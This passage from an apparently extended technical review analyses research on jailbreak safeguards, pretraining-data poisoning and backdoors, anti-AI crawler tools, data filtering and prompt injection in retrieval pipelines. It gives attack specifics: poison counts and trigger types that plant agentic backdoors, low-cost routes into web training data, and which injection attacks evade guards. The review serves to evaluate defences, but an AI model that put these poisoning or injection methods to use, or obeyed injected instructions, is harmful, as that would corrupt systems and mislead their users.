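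Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six safeguards against jailbreaks, first separately and then together. In the separate tests, 47% of harmful requests got past every safeguard, so they predicted that 47% of attacks on the assembled system would succeed. The measured rate was 57%. Interactions between the safeguards may explain some of the difference, but chance in the automated attack search probably explains much of it, since a similar gap (65% predicted, 72% measured) appeared for two filters that blocked almost nothing. An attack search can fail on a request in one run and succeed in another, and the prediction treats a request as safe if the attack on any one safeguard fails. A tester can avoid this error by following the same inputs through every stage.

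An operator can use a whole-path test to support the overall claim, and stage records to find out why each survivor got through. If the whole-path estimate differs from the one calculated from separate stage tests by more than chance would explain, the pipeline map may be missing a route, or a stage test may have used different inputs from those that reach the stage in the full pipeline.

Neither approach bounds the success of an attacker who chooses what to send. The 3/*n* rule assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, in the same proportions. Yang gives the same caution about the overlap figures, since someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them. At a survival rate of 0.6%, even an attacker who learns nothing between tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and an adaptive attacker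 would probably need far fewer.

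## From web page to training corpus

A low survival rate for poisoned documents protects a model only if an attacker needs many of them to get through. Researchers have estimated both how much poisoned text a model must be trained on for an attack to work and what share of poisoned text from the web reaches the training corpus. Different teams made these estimates using different kinds of text, which limits what we can conclude by combining them.

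### How little poison a model needs

An attacker first has to get content into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. One is to buy expired domains that a dataset still links to, a weakness that Vassilev and colleagues also describe. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and later users see different content at the same address. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M.

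Frontrunning poisoning works even on moderated sites. Wikipedia's snapshot program visits articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a page and make a malicious edit just beforehand. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit captured in the snapshot stays there permanently.

Studies of language models also used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That makes large models look fairly safe, since 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more clean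 text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison's effect, but they also need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which may offset the dilution.

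Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue a command the attacker chose. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then post-trained each model on clean data.

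The most effective trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's machines. For 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer who measured only general ability would see no sign of the backdoor.

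These success rates came from training data with 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of the total, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000. Hu and colleagues also report some successes at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents.

A fixed count isn't the right measure for every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison lowers a model's general quality. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Its relative increase on clean text, *Δ*, depended on the poisoned share of the training data, *ε*:

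*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

*C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. In a simple theory, *a* would be 2, because the poison moves the model away from its best settings by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the loss near those settings grows with the square of that distance. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues offer a tentative explanation in which rare examples carry much of the signal in the training data. Under this law, adding clean text reduces the general damage from a fixed set of poisoned documents, but in Souly and colleagues' tests it did little to weaken the backdoor.

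### Following a comment through curation

None of these experiments shows whether poisoned text would reach the training run. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating the probability that text posted on someone else's web page ends up in a training corpus. The method multiplies conditional pass rates, as in the survival formula.

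One study simulated planting text in public comments, using 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted nothing online and instead replaced existing comments in the saved pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through a common extractor and the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

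| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The paper's introduction gives the total as 0.15%, but the measured rates multiply to 0.13%. Deduplication made no difference to the result.

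These filters score a page as a whole, so a 37-word comment under a long article passes or fails largely with the article. Two results support this reading. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not far above the 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so they did little to single out hostile comments. And when Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the planted comments using feedback from the filters, survival didn't rise significantly.

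The attacker's choice of pages matters more. Graf and colleagues don't make this calculation, but these rates imply that getting 250 comments into the corpus takes about 186,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages (250 ÷ 0.00134). It takes only about 6,300 on pages already known to carry comments (250 ÷ 0.0395), because the attacker skips the 96.6% of pages where posting is impossible. The smaller number is an average over comment pages of every quality, so an attacker who could predict which articles pass the filters would need fewer attempts.

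Other parts of the estimate make the attack look easier than it would be. The 3.4% includes every page where the program detected comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (about 23%) accepted posts without an account. If an attacker never registered an account, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of random pages would rise to roughly 820,000. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and human moderators, and it assumes that the crawler returns while the comment is still up.

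The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply directly to comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. A model that learns a backdoor from 250 long documents may need many more short comments to learn it, and nobody has measured how many.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. That comparison assumes an attacker who posts on every comment page on the web. Also, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of a finished corpus, from which filters have already removed most pages. The comparison gives a sense of how much of the corpus strangers can write on, but it doesn't predict how much they will poison.

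### Why advertisements don't arrive

Advertisers can also put text on pages they don't own, without using a comment form. Graf and colleagues checked whether this route also works and found that it doesn't.

Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and runs none of the page's scripts. Most advertisements are missing from the saved page because a script auctions each slot when a reader opens the page, then fetches the winning advertisement from another server. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

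Some crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Three quarters of the ad slots then filled with a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but the samples they inspected held only automatic topic links and stray program code, none of it written by advertisers.

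This protection depends on how crawlers read pages. A crawler that extracted text from screenshots of pages would also collect the advertisements. The result also does not cover sponsored articles and other advertising that a publisher puts into the page itself.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison that has already passed the filters. They planted each of four kinds of text in about 250 to 300 pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

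| Planted text | Measured part | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | Repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

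A model that paraphrases a paragraph treats random characters as noise and fluent claims as content to preserve. Rewriting web pages would therefore probably destroy the kind of backdoor in the 250-document result but leave most propaganda in place. The backdoor would be removed only if the developer replaced the original pages with the rewritten ones instead of training on both.

Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked better when ordinary prose stated the link between trigger and command than when sample conversations demonstrated it. Such prose might survive rewriting better than gibberish does, but they didn't test this. They added their documents to FineWeb, a public corpus that had already been filtered.

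### What the model still shows after tuning

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments change a model by training models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text praising one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For a clean model, this rate was close to 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoned text added to the rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens, before and after instruction tuning on clean conversations.

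| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison had about the same effect on models of every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. These versions of the text labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning. Each score comes from only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of companies, so gains of one to three points are weak evidence that any effect remained.

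Even the lowest poisoning rate in the experiment, 0.001%, would correspond to roughly 10,000 surviving comments for the largest model. At that rate, the gain was 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor through post-training. But Graf and colleagues measured a general preference, averaged over ordinary questions, while Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Clean post-training may also act more strongly on a preference that shows up in everyday conversation than on a response to a trigger that never appears in the post-training data. Neither study tested that explanation, and the shrinking preference doesn't show that post-training also removes backdoors.

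### Tools that people already use against crawlers

Some website owners use tools that feed bad text to AI crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of these tools and tested whether curation removes it. Poison Fountain is a web service that answers crawlers with plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages.

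Three researchers checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. Zhang and colleagues then ran the full collection through their reproductions of four public pipelines. The code pipeline, StarCoder2, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited code documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2 collects code from repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to a repository for it to reach the pipeline.

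Results for text varied widely between pipelines.

| Content (Zhang and colleagues) | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in the FineWeb corpus | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-baseline's 0.1% is weak evidence of protection, because the pipeline also rejected nearly all the real documentation and about 99% of the documents that FineWeb had already accepted. The Common Crawl row is also easy to misread, since only 28% of its pages were in English. Of the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%, so Poison Fountain's text did worse than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and slightly better in C4.

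None of these pipelines checks whether a statement is true. FineWeb removes 87% of Poison Fountain's poisoned text without detecting any of its errors. A single rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of those removals, because most of the text looks like technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The same rule removed real documentation at an even higher rate, and relaxing it to recover useful manuals would also let in the faulty ones.

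Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better. Applied on its own, DCLM-baseline's classifier would keep 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The poisoned text closely matches the style that the classifier scores highly.

Page format had an even larger effect on whether tarpit pages were kept. FineWeb kept at most 6.7% of the pages that Zhang and colleagues generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine. When they recreated the format of a blogger's tarpit and filled it with meaningless generated text, FineWeb kept 91.9% of the pages. Changing only paragraph length, punctuation or the number of symbols cut that rate to between zero and 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless.

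Some of this output has already reached Common Crawl, which stored 564 distinct documents from three of the tools' public addresses in the first half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues also searched two earlier crawls within the released FineWeb corpus, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Their reproduced pipeline keeps 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, and those two crawls had captured 36, so they would expect to find about one. A single page of nonsense is unlikely to harm a model, but it shows that these pages can get into a training corpus.

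Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the faulty text and code, so it is still unknown whether larger amounts would harm one. But they did take three published poisoning attacks that earlier researchers had shown to work on models, and ran them through the same filters. The poisoned documents passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for their clean counterparts.

### Harmful knowledge that nobody planted

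Curation can also target material that wasn't written to influence a language model, such as research papers that might help someone build a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering such papers out of the training data keeps a model from learning their contents. For safety, they tested the model on related but harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

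Their pipeline has two filters. The first looks for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. A page with fewer than two of these words goes straight into the corpus. The rest go to the second filter, a classifier that predicts whether the text contains the unwanted knowledge.

The blocklist passes 91.58% of the training documents without further review, so the classifier receives only the remaining 8.42%. Even a perfect classifier can't remove a dangerous document that the blocklist passed because it uses unlisted terms or another language. Testing the classifier on labelled biology papers would not reveal those misses. To estimate them, a developer would need experts to read a sample of the documents that the blocklist passes.

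This order saves computation. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. If documents with blocklisted words are of average length, running the classifier on every document would take about twelve times as much computation, or roughly a tenth of what training took.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with a "strong" filter, which skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the blocklist flagged. Their "weak" filter did the same with the main training data and used the classifier only in a shorter final phase. In that phase the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, leaving 4.96% of all documents confirmed. The strong filter therefore probably deletes a lot of harmless biology text.

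The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering brought their scores close to chance on questions where the model has to judge each answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The effect lasted through further training on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, while safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner. However, the blocklist came from a collection that accompanies the test questions, so the filter may be better at removing what this test covers than dangerous knowledge in general.

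A filter that removes unwanted knowledge can miss a few papers, because a model learns little from them. A filter that removes backdoors has much less room for error if about 420,000 tokens are enough to plant one. A miss rate that is adequate for filtering knowledge could therefore be too high to prevent backdoors.

Filtering training data also does nothing to stop a model from using harmful information in the documents it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the context, the filtered models used it about as well as any other model. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models less able to use the passage. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

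### What each remedy would catch

Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors either delete comments or filter them separately from the article. Deletion would close this route wherever the extractor recognises a comment section, which is realistic for much of the web because 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress. Deletion would also discard useful discussion, and on forums and question-and-answer sites, contributions from strangers are the main content. Separate filtering keeps more text but gives a classifier only a few dozen words to judge. Neither method affects pages the attacker owns, so both would miss Poison Fountain and the tarpits.

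Provenance can help with both kinds of page. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. By the counts above, these make up about 0.8% of the crawl, so even dropping them all would remove little text. Attackers could respond by registering accounts, though that would slow them down. For hostile sites, Zhang and colleagues recommend watching online communities, because people had announced all three of the captured tool addresses on Reddit. But no post in their collection had disclosed two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 4,353 documents, or 88.5% of all the tool output they found in Common Crawl.

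Comparing snapshots of the same page over time would flag new comments for closer inspection. Nearly all new comments are harmless, so a flag alone is a poor reason to delete anything. The comparison also requires a clean earlier copy, and many of the pages where Khodayari and colleagues found injections had already contained them a year earlier. It should work well against Poison Fountain, which generates different text at every visit. Nepenthes would be harder to catch this way if each address in its maze keeps returning the same text.

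Carlini and colleagues propose related measures for known sources. A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash of each file so that later users can detect changes, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined now do this. The check also rejects images that a site has only resized, and it can't help if the first copy was already bad. A site can counter frontrunning by taking its snapshots in random order, or by holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones.

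Correctness checks address the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found, but the ones that are easy to run don't work well. Rejecting code that imports a nonexistent library would remove more genuine code than poison, because imports failed to resolve in 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code and in 10.0% of the code in The Stack, a standard public collection. Searching for known errors also fails, because the service writes new ones each time. Every defect the researchers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents.

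Language models were poor at identifying individual defective documents. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 among the human checkers and 0.57 between them and the best model. But three of the models estimated the overall share of defective documents about right, because their false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. A developer might use such a model to decide whether a whole source is unreliable, but not to pick out the bad pages within it.

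### Pipelines that outsiders can't test

All the survival rates come from public pipelines, one tested by Graf and colleagues and four by Zhang and colleagues. Companies that train the most capable models use their own crawlers, extractors and filters, which could produce better or worse results. Survival rates for the same faulty text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across pipelines, so one pipeline's result is a poor guide to another's. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how well the filtering worked.

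The public studies also cover different parts of the pipeline. Those that follow text through curation either stop at the corpus or train small models on poisoned data prepared separately. Those that plant backdoors start with documents already in the corpus. No team has tracked the same hostile text from a live web page to a change in a finished model's behaviour.

A developer could close much of this gap for its own pipeline without posting anything online. It could plant tracers in its crawler's saved copies of pages, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and run its real extractor and filters on them. It could then search the final training files to measure the tracers' survival rate for each kind of page, including pages that its own filters handle differently from public filters.

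## From stored document to generated answer

A malicious passage in a company's document collection reaches the model only when the retriever and reranker select it, and they make a new selection for each query. A malicious web page, by contrast, has to pass curation only once to become training text.

### How each stage selects text

The splitter can break up a hostile passage before the system stores it. If chunks don't overlap and a passage of *L* tokens starts at a random point, the probability that a boundary cuts it is about *L*/*C*, where *C* is the chunk length. With 400-token chunks, a boundary would cut about 12% of 50-token instructions and half of 200-token ones. But many splitters repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next. Any passage no longer than this overlap appears whole in at least one chunk, so splitting doesn't protect against short instructions.

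Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confundo* that earlier attack studies often used documents too short for the splitter to cut. Those attacks do much worse on longer documents, so an operator who tries them may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Slightly rephrasing the question can also halve an attack's success.

An added instruction can shift a chunk's embedding (its list of numbers in the index) away from the questions the chunk would otherwise match. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a retriever would pick up an instruction on its own. They added one hostile text at a time to 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and asked 100 questions of each collection. The text never appeared among the five documents returned. But all 1,100 trials used the same instruction, so they are weak evidence about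 other wordings.

When the researchers put a few words chosen by a search program in front of the instruction, the retriever returned the instruction almost every time in seven of the collections. The attack failed more often when the collection already held several close matches for the question, so a collection with little on a topic is easier to attack on that topic. Larger and newer embedding models gave no better protection.

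Rerankers tend to favour chunks that answer the question on their own. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three published attacks that plant false answers in a collection. They used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The attacker's answer appeared in 84% to 96% of responses with retrieval alone, and in 12% to 37% when chunking and reranking were added.

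The researchers added both stages at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop each one caused. A separate measurement suggests that splitting mattered. With chunks of 128 characters, the most similar chunk of a typical hostile document was only about a third as similar to the question as the whole document was. But 128 characters is about 20 words, far less than the 400-token chunks in the email example, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary system. An attack the researchers designed for all the stages still succeeded about 90% of the time.

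Context space is limited, so a hostile chunk that gets in pushes out a legitimate one. Palanisamy and colleagues call this evidence displacement. It can make the answer worse even if the model ignores the hostile instruction.

### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without retrieval to see how much leaving it out matters. They built a shopping assistant on a public set of Amazon product searches. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, the reranker passed its top five to the generator (the model that writes the answer), and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, served as both reranker and generator.

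The researchers tested BM25, which matches words, and a dense retriever, which compares embeddings, on 200 queries each. For each query, they took the product that the reranker had placed tenth and added hostile text to its description to try to get it recommended. They repeated this with the sixth-placed product, the first one below the cutoff.

One of the seven attacks, IOA, appends a fixed instruction that overrides the ranking task. In CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP, a language model writes the added text and revises it based on the target system's output. SRP, RAF and STS are gradient-based attacks, which use the target model's internal numbers to search for a short string that moves the product up the list.

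Three indicators track each edited product:

- Retrieval survival means that the retriever still returns the product in its top ten.
- Reranker exposure means that the product is among the five the generator receives.
- Generation success means that the generator recommends it.

In the frozen-context runs, the researchers placed the edited product directly in the tenth slot of the retrieved list. In the end-to-end runs, they put it in the collection, rebuilt the index and ran every stage. The table gives the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

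| Attack | Survives retrieval, end to end | Reaches generator, frozen | Reaches generator, end to end | Recommended, frozen | Recommended, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA (fixed instruction) | 59.3% | 69.3% | 20.5% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review (model-written) | 92.3% | 65.5% | 61.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason (model-written) | 94.8% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP (model-written) | 88.3% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
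| SRP (gradient-based) | 76.8% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF (gradient-based) | 76.8% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| STS (gradient-based) | 71.3% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On average, 79.9% of the edited products survived retrieval, and the recommendation rate fell from 30.0% in the frozen test to 22.7% in the end-to-end test. Yin and colleagues conclude that tests that skip retrieval and reranking substantially overstate the threat.

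Their results for products in sixth place don't support that as a general rule. The average success rate was 32.9% with a frozen context and 33.1% end to end. The frozen test overstated the success rates of some attacks and understated those of others, and the errors almost cancelled out.

### Where each attack gained or failed

The fixed instruction lost effect at both retrieval and reranking. Of the products carrying it, 59% survived retrieval, 35% of those reached the generator, and the generator recommended 72% of those, or 15% overall. Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to retrieval, because the added text dilutes the product's description. But the survivors must also have done worse at the reranker, since only 35% of them reached the generator, compared with 69% of products carrying the instruction in the frozen test.

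Position in the list probably contributed. The researchers moved edited products between the sixth and tenth slots while leaving the other eight products in place. The reranker put products with the fixed instruction in its top three 31% of the time when they started in the sixth slot and 66% of the time when they started in the tenth. The frozen test used the tenth slot, where this reranker was easiest to influence. In real retrieval, a product that makes the list may appear in any of the ten slots.

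The generator had the opposite tendency. When it received the ten products directly, every attack worked better from the sixth slot than from the tenth. A frozen-context test that uses only one slot can therefore overestimate or underestimate an attack's success. Testing several slots shows how much the position affects the result.

The paper's explanation is weaker for the gradient-based attacks. Yin and colleagues say that retrieval filtered out about a quarter of them and that the reranker, which the attacks weren't designed to influence, pushed the rest down. But even with retrieval frozen, the attacks succeeded in only 0.5% to 2.5% of searches, so retrieval explains very little of their failure.

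The reranker explains more, since it passed at most 8% of these products to the generator in the frozen test. But even without the reranker, when the generator received all ten products, the attacks succeeded only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time from the tenth slot. If they did better in their original studies, differences in the model, the products or the slot are a more likely reason than the stages missing from those studies.

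Retrieval helped CORE-reason, because its text repeats the user's query several times, which makes the product look more relevant. For products in tenth place, the gain was four points, small enough to be partly chance. For those in sixth place, success rose from 56.0% in the frozen test to 69.5% end to end, and from 55.0% to 75.5% with the dense retriever. CORE-review also gained there, from 58.0% to 66.3%.

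The reranker can also make some attacks more effective. In a separate comparison using the same ten retrieved products, adding a reranker raised the average attack success rate by 16.5 points, mainly for IOA and the model-written attacks. Cutting the list to five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points. Operators should therefore measure how a reranker affects attacks before counting it as a defence.

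### Guards against the same attacks

Yin and colleagues ran three publicly available guards on the edited products. They also retrained one, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, on attacked and clean products from 104 queries and tested it on other queries. The table gives the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are true and reaches 100% only when both do. Half the products in this test were hostile.

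| Guard | IOA | CORE-review | CORE-reason | TAP | SRP | RAF | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 21.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 19.7% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, retrained | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 90.4% | 98.6% |

The unmodified Prompt Guard 2 was best at detecting IOA, which retrieval already weakened, and STS, which hardly ever worked. It missed almost every product carrying one of the three model-written attacks, the ones that still succeeded end to end. Adding it to the pipeline would therefore have prevented few of the successful attacks.

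Retraining closed that gap, but the guard's training data included examples of all seven attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the guard would detect a new type of attack.

The researchers also tested the guards on the ten products returned for each search, with roughly nine clean products for each hostile one. The retrained guard's average F1 fell from 96.9% to 81.2%. In the balanced test, 2.7% of the alarms for IOA were false. With nine clean products per hostile one, the base-rate formula gives a share of about 20% (9 × 0.027 / (9 × 0.027 + 0.973)), but the paper reports 33.8%. The shares for the other six attacks, 25.2% to 31.7%, are also above the formula's 20% to 22%.

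The imbalance accounts for only part of the increase, although Yin and colleagues attribute all of it to the imbalance. Judging by the F1 scores, recall for IOA was above 98% in both tests, so missed attacks can't explain the rest. There may have been more than nine clean products per hostile one, if searches in which retrieval removed the hostile product still added ten clean products to the count. That would fit the false-alarm share, which was highest for IOA, which retrieval removed most often, and lowest for CORE-reason, which it removed least. Even that wouldn't explain the whole increase for IOA, so the guard probably also flagged ordinary products more often than it flagged the clean ones in the balanced test.

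The balanced test implies that the guard wrongly flags about 2.8% of clean products. If its errors are independent, it would flag at least one product in about a quarter of searches that return ten clean products. A shop might accept that if a flag only moves a product down the list, but probably not if it removes the product.

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and Qian (2026) propose a filter at this point that also takes relevance into account. It combines a page's relevance to the query with signs of instructions and search manipulation into a score, then holds back pages with high scores. They set the threshold so that the filter would hold back no more than 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter removed hostile pages from the context. But the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the attacks worked on the model without the filter, so they couldn't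 estimate how many successful attacks it would prevent.

### Cleaning web pages before indexing

A system that indexes web pages can remove some hostile text before the retriever ever sees it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc to test this. It contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in five kinds of carrier:

- hidden spans, which the page's code marks as invisible
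- text that style rules place off the screen
- alt text, which describes an image
- ARIA labels, which help screen readers
- zero-width characters, which take up no visible space

The researchers tested three defences. HTML cleaning removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the page. Unicode normalisation deletes zero-width characters and converts look-alike letters to standard ones. The attribution rule requires each sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage, and the model has to rewrite any sentence that doesn't. In every run, the researchers also prompted the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. The table gives the share of queries for which the model followed such an instruction anyway.

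| Carrier (Guo and Wei) | No added defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

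The model followed instructions from all five carriers, so text from each evidently survived ingestion, but the rates don't show how often it did. ARIA labels may have a low rate because the indexing program dropped most of them, the retriever seldom picked those pages, or the model ignored the text.

Each cleaning method works on the carriers it targets and has almost no effect on the others. Neither method helped with ARIA labels, so the attribution rule probably accounts for most of the drop from 9.6% to 5.1%. HTML cleaning does not change visible text, and about half the pages in the benchmark are visible variants. Plainly visible instructions made up 49% of the attacks that still worked after the defences, and the attribution rule worked best against those.

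A program checked whether the model had followed an instruction, and its errors matter when the rates are this low. In a comparison with human judgements, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the answers in which the model had not followed an instruction. With that error rate, it could report a 4.7% success rate even if no attack had worked. But when people rescored part of the results by hand, the average rates changed by no more than 0.8 points, so the program was probably more accurate on typical answers than in that comparison.

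The cleaning steps had small drawbacks. HTML cleaning added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and Unicode normalisation added 5. Together they lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. They also slightly worsened the ranking on clean pages, where mean reciprocal rank (1 when the first relevant result is always at the top) fell from 0.462 to 0.450. The attribution rule must add some delay whenever the model has to rewrite a sentence.

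The defences ranked in the same order on 2,350 real pages from blogs, documentation and forums. Adapting the attacks to the system raised their success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without added defences, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three. Guo and Wei leave testing against attackers who know the system's full prompt to future work. Chunk size changed the results by only about two percentage points, probably because neighbouring chunks overlapped and short instructions stayed whole.

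### Other models, tools and collections

Guo and Wei's defences ranked in the same order across four open models, and Nie and colleagues' attacks weakened on all six models they tested, so the effects of retrieval and cleaning are not limited to one model. Neither study tested models that can use tools, though, and these can do more damage than models that only answer.

Chang and colleagues tested AI agents that could search a mailbox, send email and run code. They planted one hostile email in a real user's archive and asked the agents ten ordinary questions, such as how to complete a routine business task. They ran each question five times and compared the results with a test that put the bare hostile instruction directly in the agent's context.

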